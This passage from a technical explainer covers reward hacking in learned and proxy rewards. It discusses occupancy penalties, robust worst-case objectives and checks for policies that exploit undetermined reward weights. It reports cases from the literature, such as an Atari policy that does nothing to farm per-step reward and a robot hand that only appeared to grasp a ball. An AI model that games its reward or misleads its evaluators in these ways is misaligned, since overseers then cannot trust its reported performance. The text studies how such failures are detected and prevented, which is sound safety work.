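This penalty grows much faster than the usual one for behavior that the base policy almost never shows. In the earlier example where a language model gives one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but χ² is about 100. This penalty also compares the situations that the policies reach, while the usual one compares only the actions they take in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities but eventually took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

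The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
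| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In all five settings, optimizing without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the base policy's, while optimizing with a χ² penalty on occupancy gave a higher one. However, the penalized results use the best penalty strength for each setting, and finding it requires the true reward, which a real project wouldn't have.

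This approach has a gap when demonstrations leave a weight undetermined. The inferred weights (1, −1, 0) and the true weights (1, −1, −2) give identical rewards on the routes the driver takes, because none of these routes touches the verge. The correlation is therefore 1, and the penalty disappears. The theorem still excludes the verge route, but only because it requires the new policy to avoid any action the base policy never takes. If each route counts as one action, this requirement also excludes the smoother route.

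### The worst case over correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work by considering every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and maximizing the worst case. With g = E_π[R̂], the rescaled proxy gain, the lowest possible true gain is

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This formula is exact, whereas the one in *Correlated Proxies* can be too pessimistic. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the guaranteed gain is 0.41 under the older formula and 0.5 under this one.

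Liu and colleagues also consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the signs of the weights are unknown, the same algebra applies with ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ in place of χ², where Δ is the change from the base policy's average features and Σ is the covariance matrix of those features under the base policy. ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ also determined the standard error of a predicted gain in an earlier section, and it distinguishes the two new routes.

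With the noisy driver at β = 1 as the base policy, the smoother route has g = 1.46 and ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = 2.53, so it is guaranteed to improve on the driver's average whenever r is above 0.40. The driver never took this route, but the route changes only progress and jolts, and the driver varied both. The verge route has no finite worst case for any r, because the driver never varied the verge.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues do restrict the signs of the weights. They trained policies for the same five settings and measured rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, the worst-case reward over weighted sums of the proxy's features was −2.41 for the method from *Correlated Proxies* and 0.65 for theirs. In the traffic simulation, the figures were −0.69 and 0.20. When they used the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, their method's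 worst case fell to −0.17 in the pandemic simulation and −0.12 in the traffic simulation. The guarantee therefore depends on listing the right features.

They also found that policies from the older method still visited situations the base policy never reached. The older method uses a neural network to detect such departures, and the network's original training had stopped too early. Training it longer cut these visits roughly in half in the traffic simulation.

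The main practical difficulty is choosing r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of four settings, using the version without features. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the true reward ended up below the base policy's. Setting r too high can cause this by making the planner rely too much on the proxy. But many of the failures came at low values of r, where an exact solution would be at least as good as the base policy if the true correlation is at least r. Imperfect training or poor estimates of the departure are more likely causes of those failures.

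Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r, or estimating it from a sample of cases where someone supplies the true reward. But if those cases came from the base policy's behavior, the driver's inferred reward would have a correlation of 1 with the true reward, and the wrong verge weight would go unnoticed.

### What caution gives up

A planner that considers the worst case will sometimes reject a real improvement. Suppose it finds a fast, rough route with features (8, 2, 0), which gains 1.5 over the usual route for this driver. A driver with a jolt weight of −6 would have made the same choices but would lose 6 on this route, so the planner takes the smoother route and forgoes a gain of 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. In Liu and colleagues' language model test, the worst-case method improved the true reward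 by 5.4 standard deviations, while the older method improved it by 8.3.

Despite these losses, a cautious planner can still improve on the usual route. It can make any change that is good under all compatible weights, such as taking the smoother route. A mixture of policies sometimes qualifies even when none of the policies in it does. For example, the planner might have only the rough shortcut from before, with features (7, 2, 0), and a slower route without jolts, (4.6, 0, 0). Compared with the usual route, the shortcut loses up to 7 if the driver hates jolts, and the slower route loses up to 0.07 if the driver barely minds them. If the planner takes the shortcut on a quarter of trips and the slower route on the rest, the average features are (5.2, 0.5, 0). This is 0.2 more progress than the usual route for the same number of jolts, which is a gain of 0.2 under all compatible weights.

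A standard result, the minimax theorem, shows when no guaranteed improvement exists. If the compatible weights form a closed, bounded and convex set, and so do the feature expectations that policies can reach, then

max over π of [ min over w of w·Δ ] = min over w of [ max over π of w·Δ ]

The left side is the largest gain the planner can guarantee. The right side is zero exactly when some compatible weights make the demonstrator's policy optimal even with all the new options, so the planner can guarantee an improvement in every other case.

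If the demonstrator was optimal and had the same options as the planner, some weights consistent with the demonstrations always make the demonstrated route the best one, because the true weights do. This can remain true when the planner has new options. If the rough shortcut is the only new route, the usual route is still best for any driver with a jolt weight of −4/3 or lower. If the verge route is the only new one, the usual route is still best for any driver with a verge weight of −0.2 or lower. The worst-case planner then stays on the usual route, even though a driver who loved the verge would have gained up to 8.8 by taking the verge route.

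## Checking a trained policy and asking for the missing judgments

We can't tell from a policy's score on the inferred reward whether it actually beats the demonstrator. In the route example, the verge route has a higher predicted gain than the smoother route but is much worse in reality. Several checks can distinguish such cases without using the true weights. They show where evidence is missing, and a person then has to supply it.

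### Comparing the features

The simplest check is to compare each of the policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's and measure the difference in the demonstrator's standard deviations. The table shows this comparison for the earlier noisy driver at β = 1, with the differences in brackets.

| Feature | Driver's average | Standard deviation | Smoother route | Verge route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
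| Progress | 5.21 | 0.87 | 5.4 (+0.2) | 5.8 (+0.7) |
| Jolts | 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.4 (−0.8) | 0.5 (−0.7) |
| Verge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (unlimited) |

The verge route's progress and jolts look as ordinary as the smoother route's. Only the last row shows that the verge route relies on something the driver never did.

A policy's feature values can also be ordinary individually but unusual in combination. The driver's fast trips are rough, so a trip with both more progress and fewer jolts is rarer than a trip with either change alone. With all features considered together, the smoother route is 1.6 standard deviations from the driver's average (the square root of the earlier ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

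A large difference shows an analyst what to look at, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong, because a policy that is much better than the demonstrator has to behave differently. If a reward model's features have no names, developers can compare things they can count, such as the length of answers.

### How small an error would cancel the gain

The next step is to check how much of the predicted gain depends on undetermined weights. Adding up the gain feature by feature gives a misleading answer. The verge route gets 0.8 from progress and 4 × 0 = 0 from the verge, so none of its gain seems to come from the verge weight, even though the gain exists only because that weight is zero.

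It is better to ask how far the undetermined weights would have to move to cancel the gain. Let Δ₀ be the part of the feature change Δ that lies along undetermined directions, and let u be an error in the weights along those directions:

(ŵ + u)·Δ = ŵ·Δ + u·Δ₀

(ŵ + u)·Δ ≥ ŵ·Δ − ‖u‖·‖Δ₀‖

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gain therefore stays positive for any error with norm less than ŵ·Δ / ‖Δ₀‖. For the verge route this is 0.8/4 = 0.2, so the gain disappears if the driver dislikes a unit of verge driving more than they like 0.2 units of progress. For the smoother route Δ₀ is zero, so no error in the verge weight can cancel its gain.

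When several features are undetermined, the result depends on their units, so an analyst should first scale each weight by its plausible range. If the demonstrations determine a weight only weakly, the analyst can divide the predicted gain by its standard error. After 100 trips, the smoother route's gain is more than five standard errors above zero. If the driver had occasionally clipped the verge, as in an earlier example, the verge route's gain would be only a tenth of a standard error above zero.

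### Mean and low-quantile scores

With a posterior over the weights, an analyst can score a policy under many sampled weight vectors and compare the mean score with a low quantile, such as the 5th percentile. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tried this on Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, starts from 12 ranked demonstrations of mediocre play. It trains a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 features, partly by having it predict the next screen and the player's action. It then freezes the network and samples weights for those features, using the Bradley–Terry model for the 66 pairwise rankings.

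Freezing the features makes sampling fast because each demonstration's feature totals never change. A laptop drew 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of training for a single weight vector, because it has to solve the game again for every candidate reward. Policies trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration in all five games.

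Brown and colleagues tested the check by scoring partly trained policies and policies that did nothing. The table shows some of the results, including those for Breakout before and after they added two more rankings.

| Game | Policy | Mean | 5% quantile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | weakest partly trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | best partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
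| Beam Rider | does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, before | best partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, before | never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, before | trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, after | never releases the ball | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |
| Breakout, after | trained on the likeliest reward | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that did nothing got the highest mean because its game lasted almost 100,000 steps. Better play also makes games last longer, so the inferred reward probably included a small bonus for each step. Doing nothing earned about a twelfth as much per step as the weakest partly trained policy. The low quantile revealed the problem because a slightly negative reward per step also adds up over 100,000 steps.

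In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the same check flagged the wrong policy. The policy with a true score of 401 had by far the worst quantile, worse than the policy that never released the ball. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about the upper layers of bricks. A low quantile shows that evidence is missing, and the policy may still be excellent. Two more ranked games, one from each of the two suspicious policies, were enough to put the policies in the right order.

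A negative quantile doesn't reliably indicate a bad policy either. In the racing game Enduro, even a human demonstration of good driving had a quantile of −113. Each score is more informative when measured relative to the demonstrator's, as with the worst-case objectives.

### Retraining on the frozen reward

Developers often train a reward and a policy together. The policy produces behavior, people compare samples of it, and the developers refit the reward before training the policy further. A good final policy may depend on this history, so training on the final reward alone might not reproduce its behavior. To test this, developers can freeze the final reward and train a new, randomly initialized policy on it.

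In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards by training new policies on them in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They fitted the rewards to 2,000 comparisons of short clips, with answers simulated from the true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the original policies trained longer, they earned more true reward, but the new policies trained on the resulting rewards earned less.

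McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better original policies produced almost only good clips, so the comparisons showed little of how to get from bad running to good running, which a randomly initialized policy has to learn. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the effect didn't appear in a small grid world.

In another grid world, the agent was supposed to stay in one of two rooms, and the original policies rarely visited the other. A single reward network sometimes gave high rewards to cells there, and some of the new policies earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging helped because the networks made different errors about the rarely visited room.

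Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran a later version of this test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They took faulty hand-written rewards for traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and a tomato-watering grid, and learned a correction to each from comparisons. New policies with different random seeds trained reliably on the repaired rewards. Training longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the insulin simulation the true reward eventually fell. A retraining test should therefore optimize at least as hard as the final system will.

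These researchers knew the true reward, so they could see whether a new policy was worse. An analyst who doesn't know the true reward can compare the new policy's features with the original's. If both policies score about the same on the inferred reward but behave very differently, a person should judge which is better.

### Asking about the planner's own choice

Suppose the planner shows the driver the verge route before taking it, and the driver says it is worse than the usual one. This one answer gives the planner as much information as seeing an optimal driver who knew of the route refuse to take it. It limits the verge weight v to at most −0.2, which removes the predicted gain, so the planner switches to the smoother route.

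The planner can narrow the range further with a few more questions, each asking whether the driver would accept one unit of verge driving to gain g units of progress. The driver accepts if the verge weight v is at least −g. Suppose v lies between −10 and −0.2, and each question tests the midpoint of the remaining range. If the true weight is −2, the driver accepts 5.1 and 2.65 units of progress, refuses 1.43 and accepts 2.04. These four answers place the weight between −2.04 and −1.43.

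These are the answers of a driver who makes no errors. At β = 1, a noisy driver answers the original question about the verge route correctly 99.9% of the time, but the last question only 51% of the time, because its two options are almost equally good. Questions with such close options need to be repeated, although a wrong answer to one does little harm.

Comparing the planner's current choice with a familiar policy is a good way to pick questions, because the planner's choice depends on whatever the evidence has left open. To repair rewards this way, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a policy on the current reward in each round, compared its runs with those of a reference policy and refitted the correction. A competing method compared pairs of runs from the current policy, choosing those on which an ensemble of rewards disagreed most. It often failed to repair the reward even with many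 comparisons. Giving it their fitting method closed the gap only in the traffic simulation, so the choice of comparisons itself seems to matter. They averaged the results over only three random seeds.

A comparison doesn't show which part of the reward was wrong. If a person prefers the run that scored lower, the correction can raise that run's reward or lower the other's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favor lowering because they assume faulty rewards are usually too high for bad behavior. This is reasonable for the verge route, whose reward was too high because the verge had a weight of zero.

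They also proved that the process can safely stop if the answers contain no errors, the refitted reward agrees with all of them, and the planner then chooses the same policy as before. That policy must really be at least as good as the reference policy, because it scores at least as high under a reward that agrees with the person's comparisons of the two. The proof assumes that the person compares every possible pair of runs from the two policies and judges each run by how far it falls short of the best behavior, which is more than anyone could do in a large problem.

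### How many corrections a learner needs

A learner facing a series of different tasks may keep encountering new undetermined weights. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves a limit on how often this can lead to a serious mistake. In the paper's model, a person has fixed general preferences w*, such as driving considerately, and each task adds a known reward with weights R, such as a reward for parking. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy.

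The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the weights still possible, and it acts as if its center c were the truth. Let μ* be the feature expectations of the demonstrated policy and μ those of the learner's. After a mistake,

(w* + R)·(μ* − μ) > ε

(c + R)·(μ* − μ) ≤ 0

(w* − c)·(μ* − μ) > ε

The first line holds because the person counted a mistake, and the second because the learner's policy was the best one for c. Subtracting them gives the third, which shows which side of a plane through c the true weights are on. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

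With d features, each such cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. The cuts never remove weights close to the true ones, so the volume never falls below that of a ball of radius ε/4. After M mistakes,

e^(−M/(2(d+1))) ≥ (ε/4)^d / (√d)^d

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

For ε = 0.1 and features scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, the limit is 101 mistakes with three features and about 5,300 with 22. These are worst cases, in which an opponent picks the tasks. Amin and colleagues also proved that against such an opponent, every learner's number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d·log(1/ε).

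The learner needs far fewer demonstrations if it can design the tasks itself. In one design, the person starts in a random state and can either stay there or move to a reference state. The learner sets the task reward so that this choice shows whether the state's unknown reward is above or below the middle of its possible range. One demonstrated policy halves the range for every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are.

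The bound on mistakes holds even if the learner never determines some of the weights. If no task ever varies a feature, its weight stays undetermined and causes no mistakes. But the first task in which the verge is open may well cause one. The bound limits the number of mistakes, not the damage each one does, so the person should inspect the proposed policy before the learner carries it out.

When the person sees only single runs, the starting point of their demonstration also matters, because a new run from the beginning might never reach the situation that the learner handled badly. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over in the state where the learner made its error.

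### Demonstrations from other environments

People can also supply missing evidence by acting in another environment. As an earlier section showed, a noisy demonstrator's policy leaves one free number V(s) for each state. The same reward must explain the demonstrator's behavior in both environments, so

β log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = β log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

for every state and action, where the subscripts stand for the two environments. In the grid with six cells and four moves, this gives 24 equations for 12 unknown numbers. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two environments determine the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent, where n is the number of states. For the grid, that is 11. Sometimes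 two demonstrators in the same environment are enough if one is more patient than the other.

No number of environments is enough to determine the reward if part of the state, like the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. A driver's choices can't fully reveal how much they enjoy sunshine, but a planner that can't change the weather either doesn't need that information. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, which holds when demonstrations in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with random wind, demonstrations under four different wind patterns left the reward undetermined, but a planner using the inferred reward behaved optimally under other wind patterns.

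Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features can also let demonstrations determine it. In a 400-state model of a company's investments, two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward depended on three known features, the same two environments determined it completely.

Counting equations works if we know the demonstrators' policies exactly, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper on transfer shows how it fails with real data. Their example has two states, and the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for each step in the second. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In another, one action has a tiny effect. These two environments provide enough equations, but the opposite reward, which penalizes the second state, explains the behavior in both almost perfectly. In a third environment,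 where actions matter, a planner that uses this opposite reward loses about 4.8 in true reward.

They therefore measure how different the two environments are. Each environment leaves a set of reward changes undetermined, and θ is the smallest angle between these two sets once we ignore the constant that both always include. If each demonstrator is within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

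C · ε / sin²(θ/2)

where C depends on the problem. Shrinking the angle from 60° to 6° makes this limit 91 times as large. In a windy grid with demonstrators under north and east winds, stronger wind widened the angle, and the inferred reward then worked better under a south wind. The formula is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting losses, because C can grow exponentially with the horizon.

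The bound for demonstrations from a single environment includes a term that grows with the difference between the old and new environments and doesn't shrink with more demonstrations.

### Choosing where to ask

When demonstrations are hard to collect, a learner should request them in the environments where they would reveal the most. Villin and colleagues choose the environment whose Hessian is largest compared with the information collected so far. In a test with 100 random mazes, this rule reached the same worst-case loss after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. Their guarantee covers a version that cycles through the mazes before applying the rule, and this version caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

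The rule often picked mazes with unreachable goals. In these mazes, the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good. A real person might search for an exit or give up, and a learner that expects random wandering would misread either response.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* has people choose between reward functions instead. The learner shows how a robot would behave under each candidate reward, and the person picks the one with the best behavior. The learner selects the question that should reduce its uncertainty most and asks it in every environment of a batch. The person answers separately for each environment, because a reward can work well in one and badly in another. The updated probabilities carry over to the next batch, which may contain new features, and the robot plans cautiously in the meantime.

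In the route example, how much a driver's answer reveals about the verge weight depends on the environment. Suppose the weight is either 0 or −2, with equal probability, and the driver is asked to choose between the behaviors that these two weights produce. If no verge is open, both weights produce the same route, so the answer provides no information. If the planner can choose between the verge route and the smoother one, a noisy driver's answer at β = 1 provides 0.37 bits on average, out of the one bit needed to identify the weight.

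### When nobody can judge the outcome

All these methods need a person who can judge outcomes they couldn't have produced themselves, or who can act well in unfamiliar environments. The experiments hardly test whether people can do this, because the researchers mostly simulated the person's answers from the true reward.

Judging how well a task was done is often easier than doing it well. Someone who scores 32 at Breakout can tell that a 401-point game went better. Amin and colleagues go further and say that if a person doesn't notice that a policy could be better, the shortfall arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This makes sense for matters of taste, but not for damage that is hidden or appears later, or for behavior that misleads the viewer, like the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball.

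A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose the person judging the verge route sees only how far the car got and says the route is better than the usual one. The learner then infers that 0.8 + 4v ≥ 0, so v is at least −0.2, which excludes the true weight of −2. The verge route now scores at least as well as the usual one under every remaining weight, so it passes the low-quantile check, and retraining produces it again.

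Comparing features still reveals the problem, because the comparison doesn't use the weights. It shows four units of verge driving where the driver had none. Whoever asks the question should therefore show the person answering these differences along with the outcome. This still misses consequences that nobody measures.
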